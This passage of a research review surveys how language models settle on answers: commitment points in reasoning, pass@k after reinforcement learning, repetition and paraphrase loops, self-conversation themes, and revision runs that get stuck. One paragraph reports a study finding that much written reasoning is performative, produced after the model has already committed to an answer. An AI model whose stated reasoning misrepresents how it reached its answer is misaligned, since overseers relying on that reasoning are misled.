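Models often continue reasoning after they could give their final answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence in texts from three reasoning models and recorded the model's confidence. They call the sentence with the largest jump in confidence the commitment boundary. In one model, gpt-oss-20b, this jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest. The boundary came 43 to 68 per cent of the way through that model's texts, depending on the task, but often only 13 to 23 per cent of the way through a Gemma model's texts.

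To test whether the text after the boundary matters, the team altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. When they changed 20 per cent of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer in 95 per cent of runs. When they cut the text at the boundary and changed 20 per cent of the numbers before it, the model kept its answer in 61 per cent. This comparison is biased towards their conclusion, because the first test left all the reasoning before the boundary intact. When they changed half of the numbers after the boundary, the answer changed in 28 per cent of runs, so the later text has some influence.

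The boundary also depends on which answer the text happened to reach. Suppose that from some point, 70 per cent of continuations end in 19 and 30 per cent in 20. If the text ended in 19, forced answers could be 19 from that point on, and the answer would look settled even though nearly a third of continuations would end differently. Resampling at the boundary would show how often this happens. Bogdan and colleagues used a stricter test, treating an answer as settled only when more than 98 per cent of continuations gave it.

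How early the answer becomes available depends on the question. Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on exam questions that mostly require recall, and found that a probe on the activations could predict the final answer almost from the start. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's predictions began near chance and improved as the reasoning progressed. Stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80 per cent of the tokens on the easier questions and 30 per cent on the harder ones, with similar accuracy. Scalena and colleagues found that the model mattered more than task difficulty, but they had excluded every question the model could answer without reasoning.

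*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) also finds, across nine models, that the most common mismatch between activations and written reasoning is text written after the model has committed to an answer. On arithmetic problems, however, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) finds that models usually commit near the end. They could often give the correct answer immediately, then lost it partway through their reasoning and recovered it later. This study counts an answer as settled only if no later forced answer is wrong, so a single late error moves the measured point of commitment later. Producing an answer once is weaker evidence of a basin than producing it consistently from then on.

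### Choosing where to branch

If some points in a text matter more than others, sampling from those points might find correct answers with less computation. In *Fork-Think with Confidence*, Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026) had models write the first 2,048 tokens of a solution by greedy decoding. They then chose one position in this text, sampled 32 continuations from it, and took the most common answer. This used 3 to 30 per cent fewer tokens than sampling 32 solutions from the beginning. The change in accuracy ranged from −4.8 to +4.0 percentage points, depending on the model and the questions.

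On competition maths, forking in the first two-fifths of the opening text often gave lower accuracy than forking later. But each problem had only one fork, so early and late forks came from different problems, and each of the two sets had only 30 problems. Forking the same problem at several positions would separate the effect of position from that of difficulty. Forking late is also risky because all 32 continuations share any mistake already in the opening.

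The method is supposed to fork where the model is least confident. It measures confidence as the average log probability of the ten most likely tokens and picks the position with the lowest value. But the formula as printed gives its lowest values where the model is most certain. With two tokens, for example, probabilities of 50 and 50 per cent give an average of −0.69, while 99 and 1 per cent give −2.31. The code may differ from the formula. In one test, an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached 86.0 per cent accuracy whether the method forked at the lowest value, forked at the highest value, or sampled from the beginning.

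### What repeated sampling can reach

If each attempt has a probability p of giving the correct answer, the chance of at least one correct answer in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An answer with a probability of 0.1 per cent has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 attempts, and a 99 per cent chance in about 4,600. An answer that never appears in 1,000 attempts, as happened with many of the facts Gekhman and colleagues tested, could still have a probability of 0.3 per cent.

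The average of this chance over a set of problems is called pass@k. To estimate it for one problem from N samples, of which c are correct, researchers compute

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from N. One correct answer among 512 samples gives a pass@256 of 50 per cent, so a single lucky guess can matter a great deal.

Pass@k can fall while ordinary accuracy rises. Suppose that training changes a model's chances on two problems as follows:

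| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96.2% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45.0% | 51.3% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt but much worse with 256. Problem B is now 100 times harder to solve by sampling, though the model can still produce the answer.

### Whether reinforcement learning makes new answers reachable

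Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training on maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem.

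Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school maths problems that it solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. In one set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly all of those that the trained model solved. They conclude that this training makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k they tested.

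They also report that the base model assigned low perplexity to the trained model's solutions, meaning that it predicted their tokens well. This is weaker evidence, partly because it covers only two problems. Perplexity is also an average per token, so a 1,000-token solution with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of only about 10 to the power −79. We can't tell from perplexity how many other correct solutions exist, or therefore how likely the model is to find any correct solution.

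Small improvements at each step can also make an answer reachable in practice. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If each of 40 steps succeeds 70 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 6 times in 10 million attempts. Training that raises each step's success rate to 95 per cent only sharpens abilities the model already had, but the whole chain then succeeds 13 per cent of the time. Before that training, even 256 attempts would almost never have found the solution.

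Later experiments found gains as well as losses. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model, whose pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off while its pass@1 kept rising. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) studied a one-billion-parameter model on school maths problems. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent and its pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9. They interpret this as sharpening because the model could already solve nearly all the problems with enough attempts, but it differs from the narrowing that Yue and colleagues describe.

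*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems and finds that some become solvable during training while others are lost, with the losses growing over time. An overall score can hide both changes. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems a model loses and protecting those it rarely solves.

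Some of these gains and losses would occur without any training. A problem that a model solves in 0.3 per cent of attempts counts as solved in about 54 per cent of tests with 256 attempts. Two tests of the same unchanged model would therefore give different results for about half of such problems. Sampling the base model twice would show how many of the reported changes exceed this chance variation.

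Part of the dispute is about what "reachable" means. With unrestricted sampling, every answer already has some probability, so training can only make answers more or less likely. Yue and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95 per cent of the probability, which rules some answers out completely. By the threshold definition from *Taming AI Bots*, reinforcement learning can make new answers reachable and old ones unreachable.

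### Compressed activations and less varied answers

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, looked for a geometric counterpart to this loss of variety. They ran 15,000 web texts through successive versions of a model and measured how evenly the last token's activations spread over different directions. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, the effective rank is

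exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

For variances of 4, 1 and 1, the effective rank is 2.38 and the participation ratio is 2. In Tülu 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter model, the effective rank rose while the model learned to imitate example answers and again while it learned to prefer some answers to others. It then fell steadily during reinforcement learning. On a set of competition maths problems, the final model did better than its predecessor with 16 attempts but worse with 256.

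Li and colleagues suggest that compression may explain the narrower range of solutions, but they call their findings primarily correlational. Their effective rank measures how activations vary across unrelated web texts, while pass@k depends on how completions of the same problem vary. Activations could become more concentrated across web texts while the model's solutions to any one problem stayed as varied as before. Recording activations from many completions of one problem, before and after training, would test the connection more directly.

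A lower effective rank also doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost information, because directions with little variance can matter a great deal for the answer. In a separate test on other models, Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance, and one model's accuracy on science questions fell from 97.0 to 15.5 per cent. Removing the leading directions instead had little effect.

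Bangera and Gupta found that their model's activations during reasoning changed very little over training. Their probes detected planted mistakes about equally well throughout training, with an AUC between 0.798 and 0.840. A probe could distinguish early from late versions of the model at the final answer token, with an AUC of 0.93, but did little better than chance on the reasoning steps.

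## Feeding outputs back to the model: repetition, refinement and dialogue

Independent samples all start from the same prompt, so none can build on another. When a model receives its own output as input, each output depends on the one before. This is closer to applying the same rule repeatedly, which an attractor requires. People often use language models this way, asking for a revision and then a revision of the revision, or letting two models talk to each other.

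### Repetition loops

The simplest feedback happens within a single text, because every token the model writes becomes part of its next input. A model can get stuck repeating the same sentence. Xu and colleagues found that models tend to repeat preceding sentences and that repeating them strengthens the tendency (cited in Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*). If a text already contains a sentence three times, a fourth copy is often the best prediction. Attention also makes copying easy, because the model can retrieve what followed the same words earlier in the text, and each copy adds another example to retrieve.

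A repetition loop can last much longer if each copy makes another more likely. Suppose a model has a 40 per cent chance of stopping the repetition after the first copy. If that chance stayed the same, the model would write ten more copies only 0.6 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent if the chance halved with every copy.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, looked for repetition in the feed-forward activations of 23 models from four families. They trained a classifier to distinguish repetitive passages from ordinary ones using as few activations as possible. It needed 20 to 61 per model, with an average of 37, and classified about 97 to 99 per cent of new examples correctly. Three principal components captured 80 per cent of the variance in these activations, but capturing 90 per cent took 17, so whether the region counts as low-dimensional depends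 on how much variance one wants to keep.

The team also plotted the activations for a text that falls into a loop. They start among those of ordinary text, move towards the repetition region as the repeated phrase begins, and stay there. The plot's background, which the team calls an energy landscape, shows how much more often repetitive text falls at each point than ordinary text does, not which way activations move. As in the Yangon example, the repeated text alone could keep the activations in the region, even if a person had typed it.

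The interventions are more informative. Amplifying the selected numbers, or the part of the activation along their leading directions, increased repetition in every model, although some effects levelled off or reversed slightly at high strengths. This part of the network therefore helps cause repetition. One could test for attraction by weakening it for a few tokens mid-loop and seeing whether the loop resumes, but even if it did, the copies already in the text might have restarted it.

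The region can also stay nearly the same when the model's behaviour changes. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B to repeat itself more or less often and compared the leading directions before and after training, with an overlap of 1 meaning no change. Training on example texts reduced the overlap to about 0.7, but training on pairs of preferred and rejected texts left it at 0.92 to 0.96. The team suggests that training on pairs changes how often the model enters the region or how strongly the region affects the output, though their estimates of these two effects were less consistent.

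### Paraphrases that alternate between two versions

Wang, Li and colleagues studied a loop across separate calls to a model. They had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences over 15 rounds, each round starting from the previous paraphrase. Each round generated ten candidates and passed on the most probable one, which removed much of the randomness. The model received only the latest version, so that text was the loop's entire state. Few experiments on ordinary language models come this close to applying one rule repeatedly.

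The texts soon began to alternate between two versions. Starting from a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate, GPT-4o-mini called it a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9. To measure this, the team compared each version Tᵢ with the one two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂),

where d is the edit distance, scaled so that 0 means identical. For English sentences, τ was 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. The score can't identify a two-step cycle by itself, because a text that never changed would score 1. But when the team compared every round with every other, even rounds resembled even rounds and odd rounds resembled odd ones.

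The instruction largely explains the cycle. A paraphrase has to differ from its input, and the version before that input already differs from it and has the same meaning. Showing the model that earlier version too, and requiring something different from both, lengthened the cycle to three steps. The model behaved similarly on other tasks where it can turn the output back into the input. On longer texts, τ was 0.80 for paraphrasing, 0.86 for polishing and 0.87 for translating back and forth.

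The team also disturbed the loop, a test most studies of attractors omit, by changing 5 per cent of the text after each round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered τ from 0.77 to 0.73, random insertions and deletions lowered it to 0.66, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Some of this fall may come from the edits themselves, since two otherwise identical versions would contain different edits. The alternation therefore seems to survive small disturbances, though a cleaner test would edit the text once and track whether the alternation recovers.

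The cycle also persisted when the program switched at random among four prompts, and when it alternated among four models. These models have different activation spaces, so the cycle can't be located in any one of them. Raising the temperature made successive versions differ more, but the cycle broke only when the text became nonsense.

### Where conversations between copies end up

Open conversations also tend towards particular themes, even though they have no instruction that would produce a cycle. Anthropic described an example in the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing and behaviour. The company connected two copies of the model and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". The copies turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence in 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, according to the passages quoted in Nautilus' *Why Are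 These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*

In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic's Kyle Fish says the copies usually moved from philosophy to spirals of gratitude and then to something like spiritual bliss. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had emerged without intentional training. In some shorter conversations, of about seven turns, the copies still discussed consciousness and thanked each other profusely, but according to the card, as quoted in Nautilus, they typically finished before the spiritual stage.

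One proposed explanation is that each copy responds with a slightly stronger version of its partner's tendencies. If a tendency grew by 10 per cent per turn, it would be about 17 times as strong after 30 turns. Growth alone could explain why a conversation leaves its starting topic, but not why it settles in a particular place.

The themes also differ between models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises later tests from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72 per cent) and Opus 4 (about 35 per cent), performativity for Opus 4.6 (about 46 per cent), and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (about 50 per cent). The figure for Opus 4 is much lower than the original 90 to 100 per cent, perhaps because a conversation can discuss consciousness without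 it being the main topic. The starting instructions also differed.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* tested the idea on debates about 20 controversial topics. A separate program turned each reply into a vector of 384 numbers, and the team subtracted each topic's average so that the vectors mainly reflected how a model argued. When copies of one model debated each other, their vectors started close to those of other models and moved towards the debating model's own region over 20 turns.

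The paper's separation score is weaker evidence than these paths. For each model A, it takes the average squared distance between A's final replies and those of the nearest other model B, then divides by the spread of A's own replies, W_A. If the centres of the two groups are a distance D apart, the score works out as

1 + W_B/W_A + D²/W_A.

The paper treats a score above 1 as a sign that the regions are separate, but its formula can't give less than 1. Two groups with the same centre and spread would score 2. The eight models scored from 1.50 to 4.08, and four were below 2.

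When different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku drew its partners out of their usual regions towards its own, and they picked up some of its habits, such as commenting on the debate itself. GPT-4.1 nano was particularly easy to influence. Replacing a model's partner with a copy of the model halfway through a debate would show whether the model returns to its usual region.

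### Revised answers that stop changing

Feedback matters most for reachability when a model uses it to solve problems. A model that revises its own answers might reach solutions that it would almost never produce from the prompt alone, but in practice revision often does no better than parallel sampling. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, argue that the revisions get stuck. They tested three methods:

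- **Reasoning cache:** the model summarises its last answer, then answers again using the summary.
- **Self-refine:** the model criticises its last answer, then revises it.
- **Recursive self-aggregation:** the model keeps 12 answers at a time and writes each new one after reading three of the old ones, chosen at random.

Because the model samples its answers, Rance and colleagues define an attractor by probabilities. A state S is the current answer or set of answers. A set of states A is an attractor if it meets three conditions. First, from any state s in A, the next state is unlikely to be outside A:

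P(Sᵢ₊₁ ∉ A | Sᵢ = s) < ε₀.

Second, A has a larger basin around it. From any state s in the basin, the process is very likely to be in A after some number of steps k:

P(Sᵢ₊ₖ ∈ A | Sᵢ = s) > 1 − ε₁.

Third, no smaller set inside A meets the first two conditions. The team set both ε₀ and ε₁ to 0.1. Unlike the strict definition, this one requires no measure of distance between states and allows a run to leave A.

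How long an attractor holds a run depends heavily on the exact probability of staying. If the model has a 95 per cent chance of staying at each step, the chance that it leaves within ten steps is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40, or 40 per cent.

If a run has a 95 per cent chance of staying in its attractor at each step, it has a 95 per cent chance of leaving at least once within 60 steps, the length of the reasoning-cache and self-refine runs. If the chance of staying is 99 per cent, the chance of leaving falls to 45 per cent. When Rance and colleagues generated new next steps from 100 states for each combination of method, model and benchmark, 92 to 100 per cent stayed in the same attractor. So a run could stay in some of these attractors almost indefinitely, but would probably leave others before the end, although it might later return.

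To find attractors in text, the team ran each question three times. One language model summarised every answer in four sentences, and another turned the summaries into vectors. K-means then grouped the vectors, and the team counted how often runs moved from one group to another. They searched for sets of groups that met the definition, ignoring any that contained fewer than ten states or covered at least 60 per cent of the groups.

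They did this for 27 combinations of three methods, three models and three benchmarks. Two benchmarks were olympiad-style maths (IMO-AnswerBench, with 400 questions, and AMO-Bench-P, with 39), and the third had 100 questions about games. On average, 53.8 per cent of runs were in an attractor by their fourth state, with a range of 23.3 to 88.7 per cent.

An attractor can also contain the right answer. One question asks for the smallest n such that any n diagonals of a convex 1,001-sided polygon are together at least as long as the rest. One run gave the correct answer, 499,000, immediately and kept it. Another made a different simple mistake in each of its first three answers, then kept to a false argument that the regular polygon is the worst case. Both runs count as caught, because the team allows an attractor to include the starting state, so the 53.8 per cent is not a failure rate.

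Rance and colleagues estimated the harm by comparing pairs of runs on the same question that both ended in attractors. In 15.4 per cent of pairs, one attractor contained only wrong answers and the other contained at least one correct answer. So at least half that share of attractors, 7.7 per cent, trapped the model in wrong answers when it could have found a correct one. Since 74.7 per cent of runs ended in attractors, escaping these traps could raise accuracy by about 5.8 percentage points if every escape led to a correct answer.

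The pairs of runs also show that one question can have several attractors. When GPT OSS 120B used self-refine on IMO-AnswerBench, the two runs reached different attractors in 47 per cent of the pairs where both reached one. In the looped model Huginn, each text seemed to have only one attractor.

Rance and colleagues also show that runs solve few new problems after entering an attractor. This is weaker evidence that the attractor blocks progress, because they count a problem as solved once any answer in the run is correct. A run that enters an attractor with the right answer can't add to the count afterwards.

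### Switching models to escape a wrong answer

If a wrong answer convinces one model, another may see through it. Rance and colleagues therefore chose a model at random for every call, from GPT OSS 120B and two weaker models, Gemma 3 12B and Granite 4.1 8B. Compared with GPT OSS 120B alone, this reduced the share of runs caught by their fourth state by 21.2 percentage points. The table averages the three benchmarks:

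| Method | GPT OSS 120B alone: caught (%) | Three models mixed: caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning cache | 37.6 | 18.0 |
| Self-refine | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 80.8 | 56.2 |

This drop doesn't prove that mixing helps, since switching between models with different approaches would make the answers move around more even if none of them improved. The better test is how many problems the runs solve at any point, which the paper calls coverage. Each method produced 60 answers per question. The figures for revision below are averages over the three methods:

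| Models and method | IMO-AnswerBench (%) | AMO-Bench-P (%) | Games (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B alone, parallel | 82.8 | 64.5 | 79.0 |
| GPT OSS 120B alone, revising | 81.9 | 64.4 | 78.9 |
| Mixed, parallel | 82.0 | 62.8 | 77.3 |
| Mixed, revising | 85.9 | 66.7 | 79.3 |

Revision was no better than parallel sampling with one model, but with the mixture it solved 3.3 percentage points more problems than parallel sampling from the same mixture. Its advantage over parallel sampling from GPT OSS 120B alone was 1.9 points, most of which came from IMO-AnswerBench. The team considers this second comparison unfair to the mixture because it gives the strongest model three times as many calls, but it is the relevant comparison for someone who wants to solve the most problems with 60 answers.

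In one example, the mixture solved a problem that none of the models had solved alone. GPT OSS 120B kept answering 17,424, with a derivation that wrongly included some even numbers. Gemma's answer, 132, was worse but came from a different approach. When GPT OSS 120B had to reconcile the two, it found the inconsistency, moved to another wrong answer, 263, and then reached the correct one, 69,169. A weaker model's wrong answer can help a stronger model reach the correct one.

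Changing the temperature or rephrasing the question at every call didn't clearly improve coverage, and mixing two models from the same family helped less than most other mixtures. This fits the idea that different models get stuck on different wrong answers. It also suggests that switching models failed to break the paraphrase cycles because the previous paraphrase is a good answer for any model, whereas a model gets stuck on a wrong solution only if it accepts the argument.

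Mixing models also makes a run more likely to move from a correct answer to a wrong one. In further tests of recursive self-aggregation, GPT OSS 120B alone gave the most accurate final answers, except when the team used the weaker models occasionally at first and phased them out by the end. That schedule raised final accuracy by 2.2 points on IMO-AnswerBench and 2.3 on the games.

On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, GPT OSS 120B got stuck early in only 8 to 26 per cent of runs, depending on the method, and mixing reduced coverage. Rance and colleagues suggest that maths problems and games give a model a clear goal to check its answer against, so it can wrongly judge its answer correct. ARC puzzles don't state the rule, which may make a wrong answer harder to justify.

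### What a user can reach through dialogue

A user's messages can also push a model away from its usual answers. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems, asks which outcomes such inputs can achieve. In Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, the state is the text and a readout function h measures something about it, such as its length or formality. From a starting text x₀, the reachable set after t turns is

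R(x₀, t) = {y : some sequence of t user inputs gives h(xₜ) = y}.

A value is controllable if it is reachable from every starting text. In practice, the team counts a value as controllable if it is reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of starting texts. The experiments use α = 0.1, so the threshold is 90%.

For measurements such as formality, which a scoring model rates from 0 to 1, Cheng and colleagues divide the range into cells and count a cell as reached if a score falls within it. With a tolerance of 0.1, formality has ten cells. Exact values are a poor target because texts consist of discrete tokens, so their possible scores are isolated points, and a model may never write a story that scores exactly one third. It would also be wrong to treat the whole range between the observed scores as reachable.

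They estimate the reachable set by running many dialogues with randomly chosen inputs. Suppose that an input has at least a probability p of producing a score in a certain cell. The chance that m dialogues all miss that cell is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N cells, the chance of missing any such cell is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ, and keeping this below δ requires

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p).

The theorem also requires m to be at least N. For ten cells, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, it requires 104 dialogues. If none reaches a given cell, we can be 95 per cent confident that inputs chosen in this way reach it less than 5 per cent of the time. Ninety per cent of such tests would miss a cell that one input in a thousand reaches. By definition, a cell is reachable if any input reaches it, but the guarantee only covers cells that inputs reach reasonably often, much like the threshold in *Taming AI Bots*.

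The estimate of the controllable set keeps only the cells that every sampled starting text reaches, so it can leave out cells that belong. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because it limits only how many cells are wrongly included. With α = 0.1 and typical settings for the error limits, it calls for 57 starting texts. A cell that is reachable from 95 per cent of all starting texts should count as controllable, but the chance that 57 random ones all reach it is only 5 per cent.

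In the formality experiment, the user asked for a story with a given formality score between 0 and 1, then gave feedback for up to five turns, restating the requested score and giving the last story's score. None of three small models covered the whole range. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) uses one of them, Gemma3-4B, as its example of the method. It reports that the model's controllable set stopped growing and covered barely half the range after five turns, and concludes that "no admissible sequence of interventions" could move the model's output into the rest of the range.

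This conclusion is too strong. For each starting text, only the requested formality varied at random, and the feedback followed a fixed template. When Cheng and colleagues added five example stories with their scores to the first message, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B both covered the whole range by the fifth turn, though SmolLM3-3B still fell short. Gemma could therefore produce the missing scores, and the stall was a result of how it had been prompted.

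The dialogues also didn't settle on the requested score. The models often overshot, even though the feedback stated both scores. In Qwen models given no examples, coverage increased with size, but even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for picking scores at random.

A large controllable set shows that suitable inputs exist, but the user still has to find them. It doesn't show that the model does what the user asks. A model that ignored every request and wrote stories of random formality would eventually reach every cell. In a test of image generators where the user requested a certain colour saturation, two models reached the whole range, but the saturation they produced had almost no correlation with the request.

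### Loops of text without basins in activation space

All of these experiments measure behaviour, and a loop in behaviour doesn't require a basin in activation space. A lookup table that paraphrases sentence A as B and B as A produces a two-step cycle without any activations. The groups that Rance and colleagues found come from summaries of answers, and the debate regions come from a separate program's vectors. Two answers in the same group could have very different activations in the model that produced them.

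Only the text carries over between rounds of paraphrasing or revision. The next call computes new activations from it, possibly in a different model. Changing an activation in one round has no effect on the next unless it changes the text, so an attractor that lasts across rounds must be a property of how the model maps texts to texts. Amo Alonso and Pavone similarly note that in dialogue, a user acts only through the prompt and can neither read nor change the model's internal state.

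Activation basins could still help explain this mapping. A wrong answer persists because many slightly different versions of it lead the model to write another version. The layers might damp the differences between those versions, or the model might just copy the conclusion from its prompt. To find out, one could take several versions of a wrong answer from one attractor and record the activations just before the model writes its next conclusion. The versions should differ in wording but leave the model equally confident. If damping is responsible, the differences between these activations should shrink across the layers. Removing the conclusion from the prompt, but keeping the argument that led to it, would show how much the model relies on copying.
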